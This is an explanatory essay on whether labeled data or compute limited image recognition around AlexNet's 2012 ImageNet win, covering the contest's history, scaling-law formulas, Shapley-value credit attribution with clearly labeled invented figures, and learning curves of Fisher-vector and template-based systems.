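# Labeled data versus compute as the binding constraint in the image recognition transition

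## Image recognition before and after 2012

Image classification is the task of naming what a photograph shows. A program receives the image as a grid of pixel values and picks a name, such as "whippet" or "container ship", from a fixed list. It learns to do this from labeled images, which are photographs that people have paired with the right name. Researchers then test it on photographs that were not used in training.

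In the autumn of 2012, a team from the University of Toronto won the main yearly image recognition contest by about ten percentage points. Their entry was a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that learns which visual features to look for. People now call it AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with his fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton. Within about two years, most of the field had switched to convolutional networks.

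AlexNet was trained on roughly 1.2 million labeled images, far more than any earlier convolutional network, using graphics chips that earlier researchers didn't have. It is hard to say how much of the jump in accuracy came from the labeled images, how much from computing power and how much from the method. The answer matters for forecasting because some forecasts of AI progress are based on computing power alone.

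### The task and the score

The contest was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), which ran from 2010 to 2017. Its training images came from ImageNet, a database that grew to over 14 million labeled photographs. In 2012 entrants trained on 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class. The organisers scored entries on 100,000 test images and withheld the labels. Some classes are much narrower than everyday categories, including 120 dog breeds.

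Each image carries exactly one label, because naming every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. This makes scoring awkward. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' own account, give the example of a picture with the label "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A program that answers "apple" isn't really wrong. So the contest allowed five guesses per image, and the main score was the top-5 error:

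$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j}\, d_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if guess $j$ for image $i$ matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. An image counts as an error only when all five guesses miss. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images that aren't errors, and top-1 accuracy is the share whose first guess is correct. Five random guesses out of 1,000 classes would include the correct label 0.5% of the time.

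### Two ways to build a classifier

The winning entries of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. The first was a fixed encoding, which researchers had designed by hand to turn an image into a long list of numbers. It sampled many small patches across the image, described each one (by the directions of the edges in it, for example) and pooled the descriptions into a single list. The Fisher vector, the strongest encoding of the period, recorded how an image's patches deviated from a statistical model of typical patches. The second stage was a linear classifier. For each class, it multiplied every number in the list by a weight and added up the results, then chose the class with the highest total. Training used the labels only to set these weights, so more labeled images gave better weights but didn't change the encoding.

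A convolutional network learns its features during training instead of using hand-designed ones. It passes the pixel values of an image through a stack of layers. In the first layer, small grids of weights slide across the image and give a strong response wherever the pixels match a certain pattern, such as an edge at a particular angle. Later layers do the same to the output of the layers before them, so they can respond to combinations of patterns, and the last layer gives a probability for each class. The weights start out random. For each batch of labeled images, an algorithm called backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would change the error, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The labels therefore shape the features as well as the final classification.

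That leaves a network with far more to learn from its images, which creates a risk of overfitting. A network with millions of weights can fit the peculiarities of its training images and then do badly on new ones. The most direct remedy is more training images.

### Small datasets and the belief in better models

Before ImageNet, the standard collections were small. Caltech-101, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues put together at the California Institute of Technology in 2003, has 9,146 images in 101 object categories, and researchers commonly trained on 15 to 30 images per category. PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005, had 19,737 images in 20 classes by 2010.

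One much larger collection, TinyImages, held 80 million pictures, each 32 pixels square. Its makers had gathered them by sending dictionary words to search engines, and nobody had checked them by hand. Deng, Dong and colleagues estimated in *ImageNet* (2009) that only 10 to 25% of the pictures in a typical category were clean. So photographs were already plentiful before 2009, but too few had reliable labels.

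Few people in the field saw this as the problem to solve. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton republished their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, in 2017 with a new prologue and epilogue. In that version, they recall that most vision researchers thought a vision system needed careful design by someone who understood the task. They mention that the leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design such a system.

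Li's early research was on learning a new category from one or a handful of examples. When she turned to collecting data on a large scale, a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said later. The doubters suspected that the algorithms of the day couldn't make use of so many images, and the first two years of the contest gave them little reason to change their minds.

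### How ImageNet came about

Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a tree, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog". According to Princeton Engineering, ImageNet's name also comes from WordNet. Li learned about the database from Christiane Fellbaum, who had spent two decades helping to build it. WordNet has around 80,000 noun concepts, and the plan was to find 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of them, about 50 million in all.

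Collecting candidate images for ImageNet was easier than checking them. The team sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. Because the engines capped the number of results, the team added longer queries ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches returned more than 10,000 candidates per concept on average, but only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to look through them.

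The ImageNet team first considered paying undergraduates to label the images. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), a talk looking back on the project, estimates how long this would have taken. If three people checked each of 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 concepts, at two images per second, the work would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years for one person working nonstop. The team then considered using algorithms to speed up the sorting, but rejected this too, reasoning that a dataset labeled by machine could only match the best algorithms of its time.

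Mechanical Turk rescued the ImageNet project. People around the world use this Amazon service to do small online tasks for small payments. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. Each worker read the definition of an object and marked which of a set of candidate images contained it.

Workers make mistakes and disagree, so Deng and colleagues had several workers vote on each image and adjusted the number of votes to the difficulty of the concept. Two "yes" votes out of two gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. For each concept, at least ten workers first voted on a sample of images, and the team used these votes to set how much agreement the rest would need. When independent people checked 80 of the concepts, 99.7% of the labels were right.

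When the ImageNet paper was published in 2009, the dataset held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The conference accepted the paper as a poster rather than a talk. ImageNet later reached 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, well short of the planned 50 million images. The work depended on search engines, a new market for small jobs and a lab that could pay for two years of labeling. Understanding AI reports that Li's lab nearly ran out of money. Little of the work depended on fast computers, so the supply of labeled images grew largely independently of progress in chips.

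### The 2012 contest

The table gives each year's winning top-5 error among entries that used only the contest's own training images. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those for 2015 and 2017 come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed encoding | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Hand-designed encoding (Fisher vector) | 25.8% |
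| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Convolutional network | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong on the same task. In 2012 the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using Fisher vectors, had an error rate of 26.2%, followed by teams from Oxford (27.0%) and Xerox (27.1%). The best hand-designed systems were within a point of each other and no better than the previous year's winner, though some of the classes had changed. Chance doesn't explain the gap to AlexNet, since with 100,000 test images the 99.9% confidence interval is less than half a point either way.

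Most accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, a result that depended partly on extra training data. A single standard network had an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five reduced it to 16.4%. To reach 15.3%, the team added two networks that they had first trained on the whole of ImageNet as it stood in late 2011, some 15 million images, and then adapted to the contest's 1,000 classes. One of these networks alone had an error of 16.6%, 1.6 points below the standard one. That gain can't be credited to the extra images alone, because the network also had an additional layer and its longer training took more computation. Most of the lead over the runner-up didn't depend on the extra images, since the standard network alone was eight points ahead.

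AlexNet has eight layers of learned weights. The first five are convolutional, and the last three are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The network has 650,000 units and 60 million weights. The only preprocessing was resizing and cropping the images to 256 by 256 pixels and subtracting the average value at each pixel. The units use the function $f(x) = \max(0, x)$. In a test on a smaller dataset, a network using this function reached a given training error six times faster than one using the usual smooth curve. Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about two points.

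Even with 1.2 million training images, overfitting was a serious problem for AlexNet. A label that picks out one class in 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels in the whole training set supplied roughly 12 million bits to determine 60 million weights. Krizhevsky and colleagues dealt with this in two main ways. They trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which multiplied the number of training examples by 2,048, although the copies were very similar to one another. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step so that no unit can rely on particular others. They wrote that without the crops they would have had to use much smaller networks. This suggests that labels were still scarce for a network of AlexNet's size, even in the largest labeled collection of the time.

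### What the result leaves open

Every entrant in 2012 could train on the same 1.2 million images, so a difference in data can't account for most of the gap between them. The amount of data may still have mattered, because the winning network might have lost with only 15 to 30 images per category, as on Caltech-101. The contest used a single dataset, so its results can't show whether this is true.

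The dataset alone had not been enough. For two years entrants applied familiar methods to it, and the winning error fell by only 2.4 points. Li began to wonder whether she had been wrong to bet on it.

The method alone hadn't been enough either. Understanding AI finds few differences in design between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s. The network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. He lacked both the chips and the images to train a network of AlexNet's size.

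A closer precedent is DanNet, a convolutional network from a Swiss lab that also trained on graphics chips and won four image recognition contests in 2011. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, writes that these wins didn't change the field because the datasets were smaller. But the wins suggest that a network with enough computing power could already beat its rivals on some tasks without a dataset on the scale of ImageNet.

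The 2012 classification result came with no breakdown of how much each factor contributed. For object detection, a related task in which the program must also locate each object, Russakovsky and colleagues separated the effect of more training data from that of a better method by changing one at a time. The winning system of 2013 scored 22.6% on the standard measure of precision. The same system reached 26.3% when trained on the larger 2014 dataset, and the same team's improved method reached 32.0% on that dataset.

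The winners described both computing power and labeled data as constraints. In 2012 they wrote that the size of their network was limited mainly by the memory of their graphics chips and the training time they could tolerate, which makes computing power the bottleneck. In 2017 they called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient". They also wrote that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". That explanation is plausible, and it comes from the people best placed to know, but they didn't quantify either factor. AlexNet combined a reworked method, far more computation than earlier networks had used and a dataset that had existed for only three years, so its win alone can't show which of them mattered most.

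## What it means for labeled data or compute to be the binding constraint

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would improve the result most while the other inputs stay fixed.

The term comes from optimization, where a constraint binds if relaxing it would improve the outcome. Economists have used it to rank reforms. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) advises governments to target the constraint whose removal would help most, which may not be the most conspicuous one. In their example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily gains almost nothing by dropping the tax if few firms want to invest. Similarly, a field that is visibly short of images gains little from adding more if its classifiers can't use them. This was roughly what doubters thought about ImageNet in 2009.

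Judging whether more labeled data or more compute would help most requires a common unit, since one image and one arithmetic operation aren't comparable. The usual choice is an equal percentage increase, such as doubling each input. Someone with a fixed budget would compare gains per dollar instead and might get a different answer, because doubling a hand-labeled dataset can take years of work, while doubling compute may only mean running the chips twice as long.

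### A formula for the error

The error of a neural network tends to fall along a fairly regular curve as its inputs grow. With $C$ for training compute and $D$ for the number of different labeled images, a common approximation is

$$\text{error} = E + \frac{A}{C^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $E$ is the error that no amount of either input would remove, for example because some test images have wrong labels. $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. The compute term shrinks towards zero as compute grows, and the data term shrinks as the number of images grows. The formula's three terms correspond to the three limits on a project that *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) describes: too little training data, computation that is too slow, and irreducible error.

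In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld et al. (2019) tested a formula of this kind on ImageNet, with model size (the number of weights) in place of compute. They trained narrower and wider versions of a ResNet on anything from 1/64 of the images to all of them. The fitted exponents were 0.75 for the number of images and 0.61 for model size. When they fitted the formula only to networks with at most 1/16 of the weights and 1/8 of the images, it predicted the errors of the larger combinations to within 4.5% on average. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) modeled ImageNet results using compute instead of model size because compute fitted better.

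The formula identifies the binding constraint directly. Doubling compute lowers the error by $(1-2^{-a})\,A/C^{a}$, and doubling the images lowers it by $(1-2^{-b})\,B/D^{b}$. For a small percentage increase, differentiating with respect to $\ln C$ and $\ln D$ gives a simpler test. Compute binds when

$$\frac{aA}{C^{a}} > \frac{bB}{D^{b}}$$

and labeled images bind when the inequality runs the other way.

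Both sides of this inequality shrink as the inputs grow, so which input binds depends on how much of each is already in use. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the compute term is 20 percentage points, the data term is 10, and both exponents are 0.5. Doubling compute then removes 5.9 points and doubling the number of images removes 2.9, so compute binds. After a 16-fold increase in compute, its term is down to 5 points and another doubling removes only 1.5, so images now bind even though their number hasn't changed.

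Something similar happened with language models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of formula to over 400 models, with model size and the number of training tokens (word fragments) as the inputs. Developers had been making models ever larger, including Gopher with 280 billion weights, while training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. The fitted constants, listed in *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025), imply that doubling Gopher's size would have lowered its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.011, while doubling its training text would have lowered it by 0.044. Hoffmann's team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

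Gopher's developers had more text available, though, and chose to train on only some of it, so an input can be the binding constraint without being scarce. The comparison also differs from the ImageNet case because the language models were trained on each token about once, so more text automatically meant more compute. Image networks are typically trained on the same photographs many times. Rosenfeld's team, for instance, made 90 passes over ImageNet. $D$ therefore counts distinct images here, while $C$ counts all the computation done on them.

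A change of method can also change which input is the binding constraint, even if the supply of both stays the same. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the formula to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. For a given compute budget, the best split for these models uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data as Hoffmann's team recommended, with a correspondingly smaller model.

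Finding the constants takes experiments that vary both inputs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), which still uses Hoffmann's formula, notes that fitting it requires good results across many combinations of model size and data. The best result at each level of compute is enough only to fit a curve of error against compute, which can't separate the two terms if compute and data grew together. With unlimited data this problem disappears, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fits the loss in that case using only model size and the number of training steps.

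### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if it makes the other less useful. Taken literally, the formula implies that compute and images are neither, because doubling compute removes the same number of points whether there are a thousand images or a million.

That can't be right at the extremes. A network with almost no training images can only guess, and more compute won't help it. Rosenfeld's team dealt with this by putting their version of the sum, call it $x$, inside a second function:

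$$\text{error} = \varepsilon_0\,\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^{2}+\eta^{2}}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the error of random guessing, 99.9% with 1,000 classes, and $\eta$ is another fitted constant. When $x$ is large, the error stays close to $\varepsilon_0$, and as $x$ falls, the curve gets steeper. More images move a network onto the steeper part, where enlarging the model reduces the error more, so in this version the inputs are complements.

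Compute and labeled data can still substitute for each other to some extent, as when AlexNet used extra computation on random crops to get more out of each labeled photograph, but only up to a point. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that, for a fixed set of images, larger networks reduce the error until it levels off at a value that depends on the number of images. The error also levels off when the number of images grows but the network stays the same size. In their ImageNet fit, the largest network worth training grows as the number of images to the power 0.75/0.61, or about 1.23. Doubling the images therefore multiplies that size by about 2.3, so a bigger dataset creates a use for more compute.

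### Three claims about data

People who call data the bottleneck of 2012 can mean at least three things:

- Data was necessary: without a dataset on the scale of ImageNet, nobody could have reached AlexNet's accuracy with the methods and chips of the time.
- Data was the last input to arrive: the method and the computing power were already there, waiting for it.
- Data explains most of the gain: of the improvement over earlier systems, more than half is due to the images.

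Edge's short essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* lists AI advances that came, on average, about 18 years after the key algorithm was proposed but less than three years after the key dataset. It infers from this timing that datasets might have been the limiting factor. The evidence is suggestive, but the comparison doesn't cover computing power, which may also have arrived late. The list also leaves out datasets that didn't lead to an advance.

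The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* makes a recent version of the claim about shares, applied to language models. It points out that Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and argues that larger and better-targeted datasets account for almost all of the difference. This argument doesn't rely on dates, because it compares models with roughly the same method but different data.

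Two thought experiments help separate the claims. Suppose ImageNet existed but graphics chips didn't. Researchers could train only small networks in a reasonable time, and the error of those networks would level off early no matter how many images they were given. Hand-designed encodings would probably keep winning, as they did in 2010 and 2011. When the chips arrived years later, the error would drop sharply, and researchers would conclude that computing power had been the bottleneck.

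If the chips existed but the largest clean collections were the size of Caltech-101, large networks would overfit. Hestness and colleagues found that ResNets trained on fewer than about 25 ImageNet images per class did little better than guessing. Networks might still win some narrower contests, as DanNet did in 2011. When ImageNet appeared, the error would drop and people would conclude that data had been the bottleneck.

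Two hypothetical worlds end with the same labeled images, chips and networks, and with the same accuracy, but chips arrived last in one and images arrived last in the other. Crediting the final jump in accuracy to whichever input arrived last would give nearly all the credit to chips in the first world and to images in the second. Yet both inputs were necessary in both worlds, and networks learn in the same way in each. The order of arrival therefore can't show how much each input contributed.

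### Why credit depends on the order

The accuracies in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the arithmetic works.

| Method | Few images, little compute | Few images, much compute | Many images, little compute | Many images, much compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed encoding | 40% | 42% | 48% | 50% |
| Convolutional network | 25% | 30% | 35% | 60% |

The extra images add 8 points for the encoding at either level of compute. They add 10 points for the network when compute is low and 30 when it is high, so data and compute are strong complements for the network.

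Suppose a field moves from 40% (encoding, few images, little compute) to 60% (network, many images, much compute). Three things have changed, and the credit for each depends on when it changes. If the images come first, they add 8 points. If they come last, they add 30, which is more than the whole gain of 20, because switching to the network had lowered accuracy in the meantime. There are six possible orders:

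| Order of changes | Data | Compute | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, compute, method | +8 | +2 | +10 |
| Data, method, compute | +8 | +25 | −13 |
| Compute, data, method | +8 | +2 | +10 |
| Compute, method, data | +30 | +2 | −12 |
| Method, data, compute | +10 | +25 | −15 |
| Method, compute, data | +30 | +5 | −15 |
| Average | +15.7 | +10.2 | −5.8 |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its members. In symbols, the credit for change $i$ is

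$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{3!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i^R \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^R\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ runs over the six orders, $P_i^R$ is the set of changes that come before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the accuracy once a given set of changes has happened. For data the sum is 8 + 8 + 8 + 30 + 10 + 30 = 94, and a sixth of that is 15.7. Before rounding, the three credits add up to exactly 20. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same rule on real ImageNet results, since there too the credit would otherwise depend on the order.

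The method's credit is negative, even though accuracy would stop at 50% without the network. In four of the six orders, the network is added before it has both the images and the compute it needs, and it then does worse than the encoding. Hausmann and colleagues describe a similar effect in economic policy. Cutting the tariff on a component can leave a country worse off if the tariff on the finished product stays in place, even when removing both would help.

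Some of those orders are unrealistic, because nobody would switch to a network that scores 25% while the encoding scores 40%. If researchers who have both methods always use the better one, the same table gives credits of 11.3 for data, 5.3 for compute and 3.3 for the method. The accuracies are the same, but the method's credit turns positive because "having" the method now means having the option to use it.

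Working backwards from 60% doesn't divide the gain into shares either. Removing the images lowers the result by 30 points, removing the compute lowers it by 25, and going back to the encoding lowers it by 10. These losses add up to 65 points, but the total gain was only 20. The gain can't be divided among the three inputs because all of them are necessary to reach 60%.

Much of the gain comes from combining the network, the images and the compute. If the images and the compute each helped the network only as much as they do on their own, adding 10 and 5 points, its accuracy would rise from 25% to 40%, which is where the encoding started. The other 20 points appear only when all three are present. The Shapley rule splits those points equally among them, which is a reasonable convention but not a measurement. Researchers can measure the accuracies themselves without any such rule, by changing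 one input at a time.

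## How hand-designed encodings respond to more labeled images

In 2009, doubters suspected that existing algorithms couldn't make use of a dataset as large as ImageNet. Between 2011 and 2015, several groups tested this for hand-designed methods by training a system on more and more images and plotting its learning curve. Their results suggest that the doubters were partly right. Hand-designed systems could keep improving with more images, but only if researchers also made them larger, which took a lot of computing resources by 2011 standards. Newer, less direct evidence suggests that systems with fixed features also improve more slowly than networks that learn their own features.

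### From patches to a Fisher vector

The Fisher vector is the fairest encoding to test because it was the strongest of its time. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) derives it in full. The encoding records how the statistical model of typical patches would have to change to fit the image better.

The program first resizes the image to about 100,000 pixels and takes 1,000 or more overlapping patches from it at several scales. A recipe called SIFT describes each patch with 128 numbers that record the directions of its edges. Principal component analysis, a standard way to shorten lists of numbers with little loss, reduces these to $D = 64$. (In this section $D$ is the length of a patch description, and $n$ is the number of training images.)

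The statistical model is a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of $N$ bell-shaped clouds, or Gaussians, in the 64-dimensional space of patch descriptions:

$$u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

Each Gaussian stands for a kind of patch, with a typical description $\mu_i$, a spread $\sigma_i$ and a share $w_i$ of all patches. Researchers fit the mixture once, without labels, to patches from many images.

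For an image with $T$ patches $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the program then computes the gradient of the log-likelihood. This is the direction in which the centers and spreads would have to move to make the image's patches more probable. After a rescaling, each Gaussian contributes two lists of $D$ numbers:

$$G_{\mu,i} = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_i}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t(i)\, \frac{x_t - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

$$G_{\sigma,i} = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{2w_i}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t(i) \left[ \frac{(x_t - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} - 1 \right]$$

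Here $\gamma_t(i)$ is the probability that patch $t$ belongs to Gaussian $i$. Entries in the first list are positive where the image's patches lie above the Gaussian's center on average, and entries in the second are positive where the patches scatter more widely than usual. Suppose a Gaussian covers 1/256 of all patches and the same share of this image's patches, and each of the image's patches in that share lies half a spread above the center in one dimension. The first list's entry for that dimension is then $16 \times \tfrac{1}{256} \times 0.5$, or about 0.03.

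Patches that look like everyone else's contribute almost nothing. The mixture already fits typical patches as well as it can, so their gradient is close to zero. If only a share $\omega$ of an image's patches are distinctive, and $q$ is their distribution, the gradient is roughly

$$\omega\, \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q} \log u(x)$$

and the common background drops out. The program also scales the whole vector to length one, which removes $\omega$, so that a small object in a big scene gets much the same encoding as a large one. Before that it replaces each entry $z$ with $\sqrt{|z|}$, keeping the sign, which evens out a list with a few very large entries.

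Because the sums ignore where a patch was, researchers often compute separate vectors for $R$ regions of the image, such as the whole picture and three horizontal strips, and join them together. The final length is

$$E = 2DNR$$

With 16 Gaussians and one region, this comes to 2,048 numbers. With 1,024 Gaussians and four regions it comes to 524,288.

With 1,000 classes and the longest encoding, the linear classifier in the older systems had 524 million weights to learn from the labels, almost nine times as many as AlexNet had.

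The linear classifier was a response to larger datasets. Sánchez and colleagues recall that the winners of the PASCAL VOC contests in 2007 and 2008 used non-linear classifiers, whose training compute grows between the square and the cube of the number of images. Going from about 5,000 training images to ImageNet's 1.26 million would have multiplied that compute by at least 60,000. The compute needed to train a linear classifier grows only in proportion to the number of images, and Fisher vectors work well with one. Some older methods therefore needed too much compute to train on ImageNet, but the field had found a substitute before AlexNet.

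### Longer encodings gain more from extra images

The most direct measurement comes from the Xerox lab that won the ImageNet contest in 2011. In *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Sánchez and Perronnin (2011) downloaded nearly a million photographs from 18 Flickr groups, each matching one PASCAL VOC category, and used each photograph's group as its label. They trained classifiers on subsets of different sizes and tested them on VOC 2007 photographs. They measured average precision, which reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every photograph that contains the object above every one that doesn't.

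| Training images | 16 Gaussians (2,048 numbers) | 256 Gaussians (32,768 numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 35.1% | 39.9% |
| 45,000 | 43.9% | 50.4% |
| 926,000 | 44.5% | 55.7% |

Up to 45,000 images, the two encodings improved at similar rates, about 1.9 and 2.3 points per doubling of the number of images. From 45,000 to 926,000 images, or about 4.4 doublings, the short encoding gained 0.6 points (0.14 per doubling) and the long one gained 5.3 points (1.2 per doubling).

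Someone who tested only the short encoding would have concluded that more labels were useless. A likely reason its results flattened out is that its classifier has only 2,048 weights to set per category, and 45,000 images already give it 22 images per weight. The longer encoding reaches a similar ratio only near the end of the experiment. By this rough count, it may also have been close to flattening out, in which case it would have needed more Gaussians to benefit from another million images.

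A longer encoding helps more when there are more labeled images, so the two are complements in the previous section's terms. Increasing the number of Gaussians from 16 to 256 added 4.8 points with 1,800 images and 11.2 points with 926,000.

Even the long encoding improved more slowly as the dataset grew, but the Flickr images may exaggerate this slowdown. Nobody checked the labels, so some photographs in a group probably didn't show its subject. The test photographs also came from a different collection, where the typical car or chair looked different. The groups were also very uneven in size. The dining table group had only 2,800 photographs, so it hardly grew after the 45,000-image stage, while the car group grew to 136,000, yet all 18 categories count equally in the average. ImageNet's cleaner and more even labels might have helped the Fisher vector more than these did. But both encodings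 were trained on the same photographs, so these problems don't explain the difference between them.

Sánchez and Perronnin also ran the two encodings on the 2010 ImageNet contest data, varying the number of classes. The longer encoding raised top-5 accuracy from 97.5% to 98.2% with 10 classes, and from 32.7% to 46.2% with 1,000. The task gets harder as classes are added, so these results aren't a learning curve, but they suggest why researchers with small collections had little reason to build long encodings.

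### What a longer encoding cost

A Fisher vector of 524,288 numbers takes 2 megabytes, so storing one for every image in the 2010 contest would take about 2.8 terabytes, and for all of ImageNet about 23 terabytes. Systems that combine several kinds of patch description need that much storage for each kind.

At these sizes, moving the data was harder than doing the arithmetic. Sánchez and Perronnin couldn't finish training on uncompressed vectors of 262,144 numbers in a reasonable time. On average, only one of their machine's 16 processing units was busy, because the others were waiting for data.

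They solved this with compression. Their method splits each vector into groups of eight numbers and replaces each group with the index of the closest match in a table of 256 stored patterns. This takes one bit per number instead of 32. Skipping the Gaussians for which an image has no matching patches saves about half of the remaining space. On a small dataset, the table lookup lowered average precision by only one point. The compressed training set fitted into 20 gigabytes of memory, all 16 processing units could work at once, and training 1,000 classifiers took about five and a half hours.

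Top-5 accuracy on the 2010 data was 46.2% with 256 Gaussians and no regions. Adding regions made the vectors eight times as long and raised accuracy to 56.1%. Doubling the vector length from there, using ten times as many patches per image and training for four times as many steps raised it to 67.9%. Adding a second encoding based on color raised it to 74.3%, above the 71.8% that won the 2010 contest. Computing and training each of the two encodings took about three and a half days on a single 16-processor machine.

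All of these systems trained on the same 1.26 million labeled images, so the rise from 32.7% with 16 Gaussians to 67.9% came from longer vectors, more patches and more training. This suggests that memory and compute were the binding constraint on the Fisher vector in 2011. The Flickr results also support this, though less strongly. With the full set of photographs, each doubling in the number of Gaussians from 16 to 256 added 2.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 for a doubling of the images. Later doublings of the Gaussians probably added less than early ones, so the gap at 256 Gaussians may be smaller.

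The same system also ran on a much larger part of ImageNet, with 4.5 million training images in 10,184 categories. Its top prediction was correct for 16.7% of test images, compared with 6.4% for an earlier system from the ImageNet team that used encodings about a tenth as long.

### Templates, parts and exemplars

Object detection gives a second test, with a different hand-designed method. The standard detectors of the period slid a template across the image. A template is a grid of weights that responds to edge directions, described by a recipe called HOG. To cover different views of an object, researchers trained several templates and kept the best score:

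$$S(I) = \max_{m}\, \big[\, w_m \cdot \phi(I) + b_m \,\big]$$

Here $\phi(I)$ is the HOG description of a window of the image, and $w_m$ and $b_m$ are the weights and offset of template $m$.

Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues built a training set called PASCAL-10X to see how far this approach could go (*Do We Need More Training Data?*, 2015). It covers 11 PASCAL VOC categories and has 81,075 marked objects, compared with 6,167 in the standard set. They collected photographs the same way as for the original set, using the same search keywords. A person who compared pairs of marked horses from the two sets preferred the new ones 51% of the time, so the added data was about as good as the old.

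At first, more data sometimes made the detectors worse, because the usual software fixed the strength of the penalty on large weights, and the right value changes with the number of examples. After Zhu and colleagues retuned it for each dataset size, the detectors stopped getting worse, but mixed training examples still caused problems. The standard training objective gives so much weight to odd examples that a few can spoil a template. A template trained only on frontal faces made 470 errors on the full set of training images, while one trained on faces from all angles made 900.

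With these problems fixed, performance still leveled off early, at around 10 templates with 100 examples each. On a logarithmic scale the curves kept rising, but very slowly. If the steepest curve, for motorbikes, continued its trend, reaching an average precision of 95% would take $10^{12}$ examples. That extrapolation is too long to be a literal forecast, but it illustrates that more data alone won't reach that precision.

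The HOG features weren't the cause. Zhu and colleagues also tested part models, which build an object from smaller templates that can shift relative to one another. Each arrangement of the parts acts as a separate template, so one model is equivalent to a mixture of about $10^{20}$ templates that share their weights. It can recognize arrangements that never appeared in training. On faces, the plain mixture reached an average precision of 76% with 900 examples, and a part model reached 91% with fewer than 200. Some of that difference came from extra labels, because people had marked the eyes, mouth and other landmarks on the training faces. Without those marks, the part model scored 79%. On buses, which had no marked parts, a model with shared parts scored 64%, compared with 56% for the plain mixture.

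Performance therefore saturated because of how the templates used the data. A plain mixture has to learn each view from its own examples, and there are few examples of unusual views. In the two-input formula of the previous section, this method has a poor data term. Zhu and colleagues expected better models to help more than bigger datasets. They first reported these results in 2012, the year AlexNet appeared.

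Part models can also look saturated when they are just too small. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015) trained them on up to 25,774 cars and 12,407 horses from six datasets. A model with four components (one for each typical view) gained only about 1% from the last two-thirds of the car images. Accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of components to 16 for cars and 10 for horses, but by 30 components it had fallen below its starting level. The researchers had to find the right number by hand for each dataset.

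Modolo and colleagues compared the part model with a detector that needs no such tuning, because it trains a separate classifier for every training example. The detector's learning curve showed no sign of flattening, but it started so far behind that its final average precision on cars was 52.7%, compared with 69.1% for the part model. Running all its classifiers took about ten minutes per image. A system can therefore perform poorly even while its learning curve is still rising. A curve may also flatten only because the model has stopped growing.

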